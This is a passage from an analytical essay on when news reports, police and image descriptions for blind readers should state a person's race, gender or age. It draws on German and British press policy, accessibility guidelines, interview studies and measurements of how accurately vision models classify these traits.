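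The third step is the weakest. If the harm comes from labelling one group more often than another, a newspaper could remedy it either by leaving the label out or by labelling everybody. The first two steps give no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

### What readers conclude from silence

Opponents of the rule argue that readers also draw conclusions when a report leaves out a suspect's origins. On New Year's Eve 2015, groups of men sexually assaulted hundreds of women in Germany, most of them in Cologne. Most newspapers followed the Press Code and did not give the suspects' origins in their first reports. Over the next few days, witnesses described men of North African and Arab appearance, and the police later reported that most of the offenders were asylum seekers. Many people on social media accused the press of a cover-up.

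The Presserat kept its rule in March 2016, but some editors criticized it. Tanit Koch, then editor-in-chief of the tabloid *Bild*, called it "unjustified self-censorship", according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. Christian Lindner of the *Rhein-Zeitung* wanted the rule reworded so that the media would no longer be suspected of hiding information for political reasons.

Whether a reader should draw any conclusion from silence depends on how editors choose their exceptions. Imagine 100 crime reports, each with one suspect, of whom 70 are German and 30 foreign:

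| Policy | Reports naming a German | Reports naming a foreigner | Reports giving no origin | Foreign suspects among those giving no origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name origin in only six exceptional cases, all with foreign suspects | 0 | 6 | 94 | 24 of 94 (26%) |
| Name half of the Germans and three of the foreigners | 35 | 3 | 62 | 27 of 62 (44%) |
| Always name origin | 70 | 30 | 0 | None |

Under the policy with six exceptions, a report that gives no origin is slightly more likely than average to be about a German. But every origin that readers do see is foreign, which could create a stereotype. Under the policy that identifies half of the Germans as German, suspicious readers are right to treat a missing origin as evidence that the person is foreign, because 44% of reports without an origin are about foreigners, compared with 30% of all reports.

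German newspapers seem to have been closer to the policy with six exceptions. Keita and colleagues found that the share of articles identifying a suspect as German was far below the German share of suspects in official statistics on violent crime. Readers who assumed a suspect was foreign when an article didn't mention nationality were therefore probably wrong, but they could hardly have known this without seeing what the papers had left out.

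### The *Sächsische Zeitung* names everyone's nationality

In the months after Cologne, many readers wrote to the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a regional paper in Dresden, to accuse it of protecting foreign offenders, and many suspected an order "from above". The paper asked Lutz Hagen, a communication researcher, to survey a representative sample of its readers. TU Dresden's *Sollen Journalisten die Nationalität von Tätern angeben?* (2016) reports that most of them had never heard of the Press Code's rule. A large majority believed that foreigners were on average no more criminal than Germans, which was correct according to the university. Yet for four of five offences they overestimated immigrants' share of crime in Saxony many times over.

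In July 2016 the newspaper announced that it would always state offenders' nationality, including when they were German. Its editor, Uwe Vetterick, explained that many readers assumed a suspect was an asylum seeker if a report gave no nationality, according to *Stellungnahme zur Nennung der Herkunft von (mutmaßlichen) Täterinnen und Tätern*, a position paper from the Austrian anti-discrimination office Antidiskriminierungsstelle Steiermark. The new policy openly broke the Press Code, which then allowed a mention of origin only if it had a justifiable connection to the offence.

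Because other newspapers kept their policies, Keita and colleagues could treat the change as a natural experiment. They analysed 402,819 crime articles from 25 German newspapers between 2014 and 2018. After July 2016, the *Sächsische Zeitung* moved about eight percentage points ahead of the other papers in how often it disclosed origins, mainly because it now named more Germans. It did not cover more crime or change its tone.

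They then used a long-running German survey that questions the same people every year. If the policy had an effect, attitudes should have changed more in districts where the *Sächsische Zeitung* had a large share of newspaper sales than in districts where its share was small. Concern about immigration fell in the districts where the paper sold well, and it had not been falling faster there before the change. Young and low-skilled people changed their views most. Respondents became more likely to see crime as a problem separate from immigration, and further results pointed to lower support for the anti-immigration party AfD.

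The effect was small. Keita and colleagues estimated a persuasion rate of about 2.6%, which means roughly that the policy changed the minds of one in 40 of the people it reached who didn't already hold the view. The difference in disclosure was also only eight points, so the study can't show what full disclosure would do.

Even so, the result counts against the simple argument for silence, that every extra label adds to the harm. More labels were associated with less concern about immigrants, because most of the new labels were "German". The result doesn't support labelling only foreigners. It also may not apply to race, since "German" includes citizens of every ethnic background, and a reader may still wonder about a suspect's family origins.

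The Presserat loosened its rule in 2017, replacing the required connection to the offence with "justified public interest". The left-wing newspaper junge Welt complains that reports now often give a suspect's origin even for petty offences, and argues that the police and the press describe refugees' alleged crimes in particular detail. If that is right, much of the German press has copied the Dresden policy's practice of disclosing suspects' origin, but not the consistency that made the policy different.

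### British police begin to disclose ethnicity

In Britain the dispute has centred on the police, who have the information before newspapers do. After a knife attack on children in Southport in July 2024, delays in releasing facts about the suspect allowed rumours and fake reports to spread, which contributed to riots. Danny Shaw writes in *The Spectator* that when a driver injured dozens of people at a football parade in May 2025, police in Liverpool tried to avoid a repeat by announcing that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the area.

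The announcement may have calmed people that evening, but it also gave critics a standard for judging later cases in which police stayed silent. Spiked's *The police’s selective silence on the ethnicity of suspects* (2025) contrasts the announcement, which came within two hours, with the reluctance of police in Warwickshire to confirm that two suspects were asylum seekers. It argues that the details police release tend to depend on a suspect's ethnic background. Two cases aren't enough to establish that forces speak up mainly when the suspect is white, but if they do, they are following the policy in the table that makes silence a clue.

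On 13 August 2025 the College of Policing and the National Police Chiefs' Council advised police forces, in interim guidance, to confirm the ethnicity or nationality of people charged in high-profile or sensitive cases if at least one of several conditions applied. *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (College of Policing, 2025) lists these as a policing purpose, a risk to public safety such as rising community tension, false information that causes such tension, and significant media or social media interest. Sam de Reya, who leads on communications for the police chiefs, argued that false stories "can take hold in a vacuum" and that the police should fill it with facts. The Society of Editors, which represents British news editors, welcomed the guidance the same day (Meadows, 2025, *SoE welcomes new national guidance for disclosing suspects' details*).

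The permanent guidance followed in February 2026, after a public consultation. Police forces may now consider disclosing a suspect's ethnicity or nationality on arrest as well as on charge, and a senior officer must record the reasons for each decision. Forces still won't confirm these details routinely, according to the College of Policing's *New guidance to provide consistency in information given by police*.

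British police may therefore add a racial label when a suspect is arrested, just when AP tells reporters to remove one. AP allows the label so that the public can recognise a suspect who is still at large. British forces use it to correct rumours, which often start with the arrest.

That purpose makes disclosure depend on what people are already saying. The category "high-profile or sensitive" is loose, and the College of Policing's consultation draft, *Media and communications* (2025), defined it as "judged by the unique circumstances". Significant interest on social media is one of the conditions for disclosure, so people who speculate enough about a suspect's ethnicity can help get it released. Lutz Tillmanns of the German Press Council, quoted by DW on a notorious case, similarly considered the suspect's background relevant now that the case was "on everyone's lips". If people speculate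 mostly about crimes they suspect migrants of committing, a rule written to cover every ethnicity will still produce uneven disclosure.

Early disclosure can also publicize the ethnicity or nationality of an innocent person. After a stabbing on a train in Cambridgeshire, police described one arrested man as a Black British national and another as British with Caribbean heritage. Later that day, they confirmed that one of the two had not been involved, as Madhyamam's *UK police are facing pressure to reveal ethnicity of suspects* reports.

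Some evidence suggests that coverage has changed since August 2025. The Runnymede Trust, a British racial equality think tank, compared articles from mid-August to mid-November 2023 with those from the same months of 2025, according to a Spectator Australia piece critical of the campaigners. It found that crime reports in 2025 mentioned ethnicity, nationality and asylum status more often, and that the term "asylum seeker" appeared about five times as often in articles about serious crime. The comparison can't show that the guidance caused the change, because the Southport riots and two years of argument about asylum fell between the two periods. The guidance also doesn't cover asylum status, which the police leave to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

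Shaw proposes a rule with fewer exceptions: police forces would state ethnicity and nationality whenever they publicise a charge. Like the Dresden policy for editors, this would stop officers from choosing case by case whether to state them, although officers would still choose which charges to publicise. Bavaria has gone further by instructing its police, since 1 October 2025, to name the nationality of suspects and victims as a general rule. The Presserat objects in *Nationalitätennennung durch die Polizei* (2025) that routine naming can feed prejudice against whole groups, and reminds editors that they still have to weigh each case themselves.

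Danish police refused to give suspects' ethnicity after a series of violent incidents in the summer of 2026, while users of Facebook, X and Reddit speculated about it. *Voldelig sommer* (Ishøy, 2026) cites experts who believe the police could have released the suspects' ethnicity without breaking data protection law. In October, *Why is the BBC hiding the backgrounds of terrorists?* (Cottee, 2026) criticised the BBC for a similar omission, after it ran a story about a man jailed for trying to join Islamic State under a headline that called him a "Bristol extremist".

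## The case for telling blind readers what sighted readers see

A newspaper that leaves a suspect's race out of a story may still publish his photograph. Sighted readers then see his race, but blind readers learn it only if the alt text mentions it. Under the principle of equal access, the alt text should include his race even though the story doesn't.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

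1. A description owes a blind reader what a sighted reader gets from the image.
2. Sighted readers take in a person's apparent race, gender and age at a glance.
3. A description of a person should therefore state their apparent race, gender and age.

The Cooper Hewitt museum in New York comes close to accepting all three. As a rule, its *Guidelines for Image Description* tell writers to pass on whatever they can see to people who can't, and add that instincts for political correctness tend to remove information. Tracey, a blind interviewee in *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), gave another reason to describe appearance, which is that leaving it out may suggest that blind people don't need this information or never judge anyone by it.

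### How much a description owes

No description can include everything in a picture. Cooper Hewitt suggests about fifteen words for alt text, and the invented photograph of the clinic's waiting room has five people in it. Describing each person's race, gender and age in two or three words would take ten to fifteen words, leaving little or no room for anything else, such as the reception desk.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making websites usable by disabled people, require a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", which can give less information than the image. They also let writers mark a purely decorative image so that screen readers skip it. In the insurance file about a fall, the photograph is there to show the puddle, so alt text about the puddle could meet the standard without mentioning anyone's race. A writer who follows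 WCAG therefore has to judge which details are relevant, but Bennett and colleagues point out that best practices for alt text don't explain when or how to describe someone's appearance.

Supporters of equal access object that a relevance test lets the describer, rather than the blind person, decide what matters. *Describing Diversity* (Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock, 2020), a British study of how theatres describe actors to blind audiences, quotes a theatre professional who said that relevance "introduces issues of power", since somebody has to decide what is relevant. An audio describer in the study wanted blind people to have the same visual information as everyone else, along with "the freedom to dismiss it if irrelevant to them". This improves on the first premise by explaining why equal information matters. A sighted visitor to the clinic's website can notice that the director is Black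 and think no more of it, or can find it the most interesting thing on the page. A writer who leaves the director's race out of the alt text makes that choice for the blind visitor.

Ignoring a detail takes more effort for a listener than for a viewer, who can easily ignore a face. Some blind theatregoers have told describers that they don't mind this, and let details they don't need "wash over" them. But they had chosen to spend an evening with one play, and someone going through forty photographs in a social media feed may be less patient.

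Cooper Hewitt deals with this by writing two texts for an image. A screen reader reads out the short one by default, and the visitor can choose to hear the longer one. For one photograph, the short text is "A man plays a tenor saxophone", while the long description begins with "a medium-dark skinned man" and goes on to his pinstripe suit and striped pink tie. Only one of the museum's dozen or so example short texts about people mentions skin tone. It describes a portrait of Michelle Obama, and another short text for the same painting leaves skin tone out. In practice, then, the museum with the best-known guidelines for sharing whatever is visible usually mentions skin tone only to visitors who ask for more.

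An AI assistant that answers questions can provide the same details without anyone writing the long description in advance. Either way, the reader has to know there is more to ask about. Another of Cooper Hewitt's short texts, "Group of children playing on an accessible playground structure", doesn't indicate that the long version describes the children's skin tones, or that two of them use wheelchairs.

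### What sighted people get from a glance

The research on sorting faces gives good evidence that sighted people notice race quickly. They also notice gender. When Facebook first developed its automatic alt text, 30 people picked out three to ten prominent things in each of a sample of photographs. Hanley and colleagues explain that gender words came up often enough to include, but the company dropped them because it considered gender a matter of personal identity.

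But people can notice something without paying attention to it. Sophie, another of Bennett and colleagues' participants, feared that a writer's choice of emphasis could bias the reader, so that "you're not getting the same information as if you were just looking". A viewer sees the saxophonist's skin, suit and puffed-out cheeks together and may think only about the music. A sentence has to put one of them first, and because readers assume each detail is there for a reason, "medium-dark skinned" can seem to be a comment on the man as well as a fact about the picture.

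A description can also give blind people more than sighted people get. One listener in *Describing Diversity* recalled a production that had asked the describer to call someone "they". Nothing on stage conveyed the pronoun, so only people with headsets learned it. The listener found this "not good, not bad, just different".

So a description can't exactly match the experience of glancing at a picture. A blind reader knows less than a sighted one if the description leaves out skin tone, and probably thinks about skin tone more if it's included. A website could weaken the implication that skin tone matters by mentioning it in every description, as a stock-photo catalogue does with race, but several of Bennett and colleagues' participants expected that this would make appearance more prominent for them than it is for sighted people. Their objection is a reason not to mention skin tone every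 time, but it's much weaker where a sighted viewer would also stop and think about race, as with a photograph of a lone Black pupil outside a segregated school.

The second premise also concerns only apparent race, gender and age. What people can learn about someone's identity from a photograph is a separate problem, and the case for equal access, however strong, wouldn't justify stating more than a sighted person can see.

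### What readers assume when nobody tells them

The designer Tolu Adegbite argues that readers still picture someone in particular when a description leaves out race, which makes leaving it out a less safe compromise. *The case for describing race in alternative text attributes* (Adegbite, 2022) quotes the deafblind lawyer Haben Girma, who is no longer surprised when blind people tell her they thought she was white. Girma's advice is "don't skip race". Adegbite, who is Black, grew up reading books whose characters were white or seemed to be, and didn't find one with a Black main character until middle school. Alt text that never mentions race could have the same effect. If 30 of the 100 people pictured on a website are people of colour, a blind reader who assumes that everyone is white will picture a company with no people of colour.

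University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* cites the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson, who suggests instead that someone who reads "a person" will probably imagine a person much like themselves. By her account, a Black reader would tend to picture a Black person, while Adegbite would expect many readers to picture a white one. Neither offers measurements, and Girma's experience concerns people's assumptions about her rather than an experiment with captions. Still, they agree that readers imagine a person's race when the description doesn't give it, and either guess will often be wrong.

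Adegbite's three examples are photographs from the era of racial segregation in the United States. In one, Elizabeth Eckford, one of the first Black students at a white school in Little Rock, Arkansas, walks ahead of a hostile crowd. Without race, the alt text reads "Woman walking ahead of crowd, with woman screaming behind her", which could describe an ordinary quarrel. Another shows Ruby Bridges leaving her school with US marshals, and the third shows a Black man drinking from a segregated water fountain.

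These are convincing cases of harmful omission, but even an editor who mentions race only when it is relevant would mention it in all three, because the pictures are about segregation. The cases don't show whether to mention race in a picture of a woman using payroll software. For that picture, Adegbite's argument depends on the combined effect of many descriptions. One omission does little harm, but a reader who never hears about anyone's race may get a false idea of who uses the software or who appears in advertisements.

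### Guidelines that disagree

Published guidelines weigh these considerations differently. Hanley and colleagues reproduce the rules of the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago, which, like Cooper Hewitt, had Sina Bahram as its accessibility consultant. The University of Bath's *Making images on a web page accessible* has a much stricter rule.

| Guideline | Race, ethnicity or skin tone | Gender |
|---|---|---|
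| Cooper Hewitt | Skin tone when clearly visible, "black" or "white" where obvious, other ethnic terms where known and verified | State it if the person clearly performs it or the writer can verify it |
| Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago | Visible appearance when it matters for understanding the content, usually as "light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" | "Person", unless gender is clearly evident and verifiable |
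| University of Colorado Boulder | State it if it's essential to understanding the image in context | The same test, with "person" often the safer word for a stranger |
| University of Bath | Only if the page makes it relevant | Only if the page makes it relevant |

The two museums shared a consultant, but their guidance differs. Chicago adds a test of importance, so a writer there could leave out the saxophonist's skin tone, while Cooper Hewitt would expect it in the long description. Both museums list words for age, from "baby" to "older person", and don't ask for any special reason to use them. Bahram defends mentioning skin colour but not ethnicity by arguing that a viewer can see skin colour but has to infer ethnicity. He also warns against avoiding a subject because it is difficult, which he calls "implicit censorship".

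*Style and Language* (2026), from the American public broadcaster WGBH, tells writers not to omit uncomfortable content, and its sample description of a puffin includes the white liquid "projecting from its tail end". But it considers the colours of the orbits in a diagram of the planets excessive, because a student doesn't need them to understand orbits. These two pieces of advice don't settle whether to mention the race of an astronaut in the same textbook. Students don't need to know it to understand orbits, but discomfort would be a bad reason to leave it out.

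*What we've learned about alt text* (2025) applies the University of Bath's rule to a photograph of four postgraduates laughing together on campus. According to the post, their race and gender probably aren't necessary on a general recruitment page, where the picture could even count as decorative. On a page about diversity, the alt text would give each student's race and gender. The post labels the picture "A diverse group of students", so a blind reader learns that the group's diversity was worth mentioning but doesn't learn the students' races or genders.

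On the recruitment page, equal access and relevance can lead to different alt text. The university may have only wanted a cheerful picture, but a sighted applicant from Nigeria can look at it to see whether any of the students are Black, and a blind applicant from Nigeria can't. The alt text can leave race out if relevance depends on what the university meant, but the case for including it is much stronger if relevance depends on what applicants want to learn. The university also can't know which applicants will read the page.

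The University of Colorado Boulder advises its writers to ask whether race, gender or age is essential, but also to remember that omitting such details can reinforce the idea of a default person. When race isn't essential to a photograph, this advice gives writers a reason to leave it out and a reason to mention it.

Universities also disagree about what to do when a writer is unsure how to describe someone. Bath tells writers not to describe people they can't contact if they doubt that a description would be accurate, respectful and relevant. At a conference that Bath's staff attended, some people from other universities preferred to describe people anyway, for the sake of diversity, and to be open about it if someone said they had got it wrong. The group reached no clear decision. The University of Leeds' *Images* tells writers to avoid assuming race or gender.

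In *How alt text can stop visual data journalism being 'unequal' experience*, Cassidy (2024) explains that BBC alt text should mention race or ethnicity only when relevant, in line with the BBC News style guide. Cassidy, who is blind, led the project that produced the guidance and says he wants blind audiences to have an equal experience. Nearly 800 BBC journalists have trained with the guidance, according to *Make your news articles more accessible by improving alt text descriptions*, on the trade website Journalism.co.uk.

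Leaving out a person's race has a different effect in alt text than in a news story. When a story omits a shoplifter's race, no reader learns it from the story, but when the alt text for his photograph omits it, everyone except blind readers still learns it from the picture. The omission also can do little to stop the public from associating his group with crime, because most people can see him. An editor worried about that association could choose a photograph of the shop instead, which would treat sighted and blind readers alike.

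A better defence of the BBC's rule is that the words "A Black man leaves court" imply much more strongly than a photograph of him does that his race matters to the case. This defence is weaker for appearance terms, especially when the alt text also mentions his grey coat and glasses, because skin tone is then one visible detail among several.

### Audio description in the theatre

Theatres have more room for such details than news websites do. Audio description is a spoken commentary that blind audience members hear through headsets, mostly during gaps in the dialogue. In Britain they can also listen beforehand to an Audio Introduction, a 10 to 15 minute description of the set, costumes and characters.

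Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed 26 of these introductions from VocalEyes, an organisation that describes around 200 productions a year. Describers usually gave ages by decade, such as "in her 20s". They were less consistent about race. When all the characters were white, describers didn't mention skin colour, but another introduction announced "an all-Black cast". In plays with both Black and white actors, describers almost always mentioned or suggested that a character was Black, but they indicated that a character was white mainly to draw a contrast with a Black character or when the play was about race. Hannah Thompson, one of the study's leaders, who is partially blind, recalls in *Inclusive Description for Equality and Access (IDEA)* realising that she often wasn't getting the details about diversity that people around her could see.

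The team then surveyed 219 people (71 blind and visually impaired people, 68 theatre professionals and 80 audio describers) and interviewed 22 in depth. Most thought describers should mention personal characteristics when relevant. At a later workshop, describers defined a relevant detail as one where "an outcome would be different" without it, which is close to the deletion test. But they counted more than following the plot as an outcome. They thought a blind theatregoer should also be able to talk about the production in a bar afterwards without discovering that everyone else knew something she didn't.

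If the relevance test includes that conversation, it comes much closer to equal access, since friends may discuss anything they saw, but it also becomes less useful for deciding what to leave out. A describer can predict that people will talk about a woman playing Hamlet, but probably not that one listener will want to know whether any of the soldiers looked like him.

Theatre professionals were less willing than the other two groups to treat casting decisions as a reason for describing someone. Some directors choose actors without regard to race or disability and want the audience to concentrate on the performance. Announcing an actor's race can seem to undermine that aim, and one theatre professional said that celebrating inclusive casting in the description "almost defeats the purpose". Hutchinson and colleagues reply that leaving out these details hides the cast's diversity only from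 blind people. Sighted people can notice an actor's race even if they then disregard it, and a blind person of colour may want to know that somebody like them is on stage.

They recommend briefly mentioning the mix of the cast at the start and giving more detail later where it matters. If every actor is white, the describer can say so once in the introduction instead of repeating it for each character. If most are actors of colour, the describer can say that and then identify the white actor as white. In a mixed cast, the introduction should describe everybody. This saves a lot of words but depends on having an introduction. A model writing alt text for a single photograph has nowhere to set out such a default, and it usually has no information about which other pictures the reader has come across.

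Hinting at a characteristic can be worse than either stating it or leaving it out. One listener heard so much about a character's outfits that they began to suspect the character was trans, and months later still didn't know. Fryer (2023), in *Erasure or over-exposure?*, draws on psychology to argue that people need to tell characters apart to become involved in a story. Sighted people can do this by looking, but the features that distinguish characters are often socially sensitive, such as race, age and body shape. A describer who avoids all of them may leave the listener unsure who is who. *Describing Diversity* influenced the audio-description policy of the British television company ITV, according to Royal Holloway Students' Union.

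### What blind people say they want

Blind people also disagree about whether descriptions should mention race. Stangl and colleagues (2020) asked blind and low-vision people what they wanted to know about images on different kinds of website. One result, as Hanley and colleagues summarise it, was that for images on social networks, people wanted to know the gender, race and physical appearance of those pictured. Bennett and colleagues report that some participants wanted race mentioned if the image related to social justice, others wanted it at any time as part of basic access, and others doubted that a describer could judge it accurately.

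Bennett and colleagues looked for people who use image descriptions and might themselves be described wrongly. All 25 participants used screen readers. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were non-binary, transgender or otherwise not cisgender, and three belonged to both groups. Fourteen were totally blind, and 17 had visual memories of what people look like. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered race, gender and disability, but not age as a separate topic.

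Overall, participants wanted to know more about people's appearance than descriptions gave them. Eleven often wondered what people looked like and thought the information should be available, though all but one of the 11 felt embarrassed to ask. Four situations came up repeatedly:

| When appearance matters | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is the topic of conversation | 19 | Jay might have challenged someone for using an in-group word, but a sighted friend explained that the writer was a person of colour |
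| Learning who appears in the media | 13 | Sasqya wanted to know whether the people advertising a hair product had hair like hers |
| Reading a room and finding people like oneself | 12 | Sophie, who is Indian, learned late that a colleague was Black, and thought they might have talked about race sooner |
| Looking for particular perspectives | 10 | Kai searched blogs and websites to find out whether a business's owner was a Black woman |

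(In its discussion of the interviews, the paper gives 12 for the media and 13 for reading a room.)

The information in each example was relevant to the person who wanted it, so someone who would mention these traits only when they are relevant could accept all four examples. But whoever writes the description often can't foresee what a reader will need. Jay asked about the author of a post, and the answer might have been in a profile picture unrelated to the conversation. Bennett and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging appearance details in descriptions of profile pictures and other public images, and giving them lower priority for photographs that only friends will see.

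Participants rarely described themselves in the way they wanted others described. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least once a month, 21 wrote descriptions or got help with them. Twenty regularly mentioned what they were doing and 20 mentioned clothes, but only three regularly included their race, gender and disabilities, and not every time. Aqua repeated the information every few photographs, because the point of any one picture might be a new bracelet.

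These habits don't show that appearance matters less than participants claimed, because all 22 assumed that most people who saw their photographs already knew them, and most thought their friends didn't need reminding. Of the 19 who didn't usually describe their appearance, 11 would consider doing so for a public image, and 16 for an image connected with a talk about their race, gender or disabilities. Their habits are therefore good evidence about photographs for friends but weak evidence about photographs on a news site, where hardly any reader knows the person pictured.

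Some participants also saw risks. Yvonne worried that expecting people to describe themselves could pressure those from minorities to reveal more than they wanted to. Marvelette feared that mentioning race, gender and disability would embolden prejudiced blind people, though she didn't think blind people should be kept from knowing.

Mistakes about gender hurt more participants than mistakes about race. Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented them. Nine of the 11 who weren't cisgender said being misrepresented had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. The numbers are small, but wrongly calling someone a woman may do more harm than wrongly calling someone Asian, even though people mention gender far more freely than race.

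Participants agreed most about wording. They wanted describers who knew them to use the words they used for themselves. When a describer can't confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details to category terms, such as "a person with darker skin" rather than "a Black person". The same number wanted AI systems to use appearance terms. Two participants who moderated Facebook groups recommended mentioning approximate skin tone and hairstyle instead of assuming race, and clothes, accessories and hairstyle instead of assuming gender.

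Appearance terms also have problems. Some participants of colour thought that "light" and "dark" could feed prejudice based on skin shade. Hoang asked about "medium skin tone": "If you don't have color perception, what does that mean?" Two participants argued that sighted describers should share any assumptions they have made about someone's identity, because withholding them keeps blind people from knowing what sighted people think they see. In *Describing Diversity*, a theatre professional who uses audio description said that "dark skin and curly hair" means nothing when the person looks African-Caribbean, and describers disagreed about whether to name race or describe features. Bennett and colleagues' participants may therefore have been nearly unanimous partly because others had often put them in the wrong category.

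Bennett recruited through her own contacts and leaders of activist groups, so her participants were probably more comfortable talking about identity than most blind people. The sample included no cisgender white people. The counts don't measure what share of all blind users want race in descriptions, but they do show that some have a use for it.

Six people in the group thought companies should release AI that describes race, gender and disability, hoping that its accuracy would improve. Parker preferred "something rather than nothing", even if some identities were wrong. Nine wanted companies to wait, and ten doubted that AI should describe people's appearance at all. Several had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that sometimes guessed age and gender. The app had described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, as "a 35-year-old woman looking happy" in some photographs and "a 50-year-old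 man looking happy" in others.

Twenty-four of the 25 also wanted people to control how AI described them and to be able to opt out of analysis. The argument for equal access doesn't address this limit. If the person in a photograph opts out, sighted readers can still see them, but a blind reader gets no description. Participants suggested letting people supply their own details, such as pronouns from a profile, and letting listeners choose how much to hear. Those controls could work on a social network where the person pictured has an account. They would do little for a stranger in the background, or for a blind user who points a phone at a waiting room. Most automatic descriptions at the time left out race, gender and disability, so participants were largely judging a feature they had never used.

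## What a picture shows and what must be guessed

An attribute can be relevant to a reader but impossible to tell from a picture. Seeing AI would have been wrong about Creo even if it had assigned the same gender in every photograph, because neither "man" nor "woman" fits Creo. A reader who only wanted to know what Creo was doing did not need either word.

### Three separate doubts

Hanley and colleagues argue that companies should separate three questions about a label. The first is whether the classifier applies it accurately. Mislabelling a person is worse than mistaking an apple for a pear, and a blind reader who can't check the label may repeat it to the person pictured. The second is whether anyone could determine the label from someone's appearance at all. Categories such as race have no fixed boundaries, and much of what places someone in them, such as ancestry, doesn't show in a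 photograph. The third is salience, or whether the attribute matters in this picture and to this reader.

Their example of a wheelchair shows that an easy label can still be the wrong thing to mention. A model can probably recognise most wheelchairs with high confidence, and people agree on what a wheelchair is, which settles accuracy and category but not salience. If a theatre publishes a photograph of its new step-free entrance, the alt text should mention that the woman entering uses a wheelchair. If the same woman appears in a photograph of the theatre's accounts team, mentioning it may draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with the page.

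Even when a trait is relevant to a request, the picture may not give enough evidence to identify it. If someone asks an assistant whether any of the doctors in a team photograph are Hispanic, ethnicity is clearly relevant, but the photograph may not show whether any of them are.

A confidence score doesn't settle all three doubts. A model's 98% confidence in the tag "Asian" means, at best, that people who label photographs would almost certainly choose the same word. So when Facebook requires extra confidence before it states sensitive tags, it addresses only accuracy.

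### Appearance, category and identity

A writer can describe how someone looks, place them in a category, or report what they call themselves. The three often agree, but they don't have to, as these invented people show:

| Attribute | Appearance term | Category term an onlooker might choose | The person's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Light-brown skin, curly black hair | Hispanic | Moroccan |
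| Gender | Short hair, a suit and tie | Man | Non-binary |
| Age | White hair, lined face | Elderly | 58, and not old |

Appearance is the least reliable guide to race when the category isn't defined by appearance. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) points out that "Hispanic" refers to linguistic origin, so Hispanic people can have any appearance. It compared how two human reviewers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 300 AI-generated pictures of people. On "Hispanic", their agreement was only 0.463, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini tended to answer "Hispanic" for people the reviewers called White. Because the people in these pictures don't exist and have no ancestry, the reviewers and the model were disagreeing only about appearance.

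The problem remains whichever categories are used. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled people in a huge collection of web images, states that no set of racial categories can be objectively valid. To find clear examples, it kept a picture only if three models all assigned the race that the caption suggested. The remaining pictures show people whose appearance matches what models associate with their group, so a system trained on them will learn little about anyone else.

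Onlookers usually describe a person's gender with the word that person would choose, but a photograph can't show when they are wrong. Tests of AI models generally can't show it either. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) took its gender labels from captions written by strangers, and stressed that nobody had asked the people pictured their gender. A score of 97% on such a test means the model agrees with onlookers 97% of the time. If everyone who sees a photograph of a non-binary person takes them for a man, a model that answers "man" is marked correct.

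Age is different because a date of birth is a plain fact, even if the picture doesn't show it. Age also comes in degrees, and some words for it are safer to use than others. Facebook's list of permitted tags included "baby" and "child" but left out "young" as "fuzzy and context-dependent". People agree fairly well about who is a baby, but "young" and "elderly" both depend on context. A 35-year-old, for example, is young for a judge but old for a gymnast.

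Age estimates are also more accurate for young children, which supports using the word "baby". *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested a model that estimates age from a face. Its average error was nine months for children up to five and about four years for people over 45. It overestimated young people's ages and underestimated old people's. On one collection of photographs that recorded both real age and how old people looked, the model estimated apparent age better than real age, with average errors of 4.22 and 4.75 years respectively.

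Describing people by decade, as British theatre describers do, is less vague than "young" but can still mislead. If every estimate were wrong by exactly five years, half of all people would end up in the wrong decade. A woman of 37 would be described as "in her thirties" if the estimate was too low, but "in her forties" if it was too high.

### How accurate models are for different groups

Models now agree with people about gender in most clear photographs. All the models in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) matched human annotators more than 94% of the time, though most of the images showed gender clearly.

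Race is much harder, and the difficulty depends on the group. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested models on about 2,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection in which annotators recorded each person's perceived race, gender and age group. The photographs covered seven racial groups equally, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. Two of the best models, both small and open, gave these results when they could see some of the background:

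| Perceived race | InternVL2.5 correct | Qwen2.5-VL correct |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 92% | 87% |
| Black | 90% | 87% |
| White | 80% | 84% |
| Indian | 70% | 76% |
| Middle Eastern | 58% | 54% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 54% | 39% |
| Southeast Asian | 42% | 51% |
| All groups | 69% | 68% |

On the same photographs, both models were right about perceived gender 97% of the time.

Some of the racial errors come from labels that people would also disagree about, but this can't explain all of them. One model called 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while another with the same image encoder and training process but a different language model mostly called them Indian or White. If the faces were simply ambiguous, both models should have made similar mistakes.

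Training a model for the task helps. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, adapted a Google model to FairFace and reached 81% accuracy for race, 96% for gender and 80% for age in five broad groups. Leaving out the difficult categories raises the score further. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95 to 96% accuracy on race for two classifiers, after dropping "Middle Eastern" and "Latino/Hispanic" and testing on generated faces whose intended race was known. That is reasonable for a laboratory check, but a captioning system will also have to describe pictures of Middle Eastern and Latino people, and with only four labels it will have to mislabel them or leave race out.

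These differences matter even if a company states race only when its model is confident. If the model is more confident about groups it identifies more accurately, the company will unintentionally label Black and East Asian people by race far more often than Latino or Southeast Asian people.

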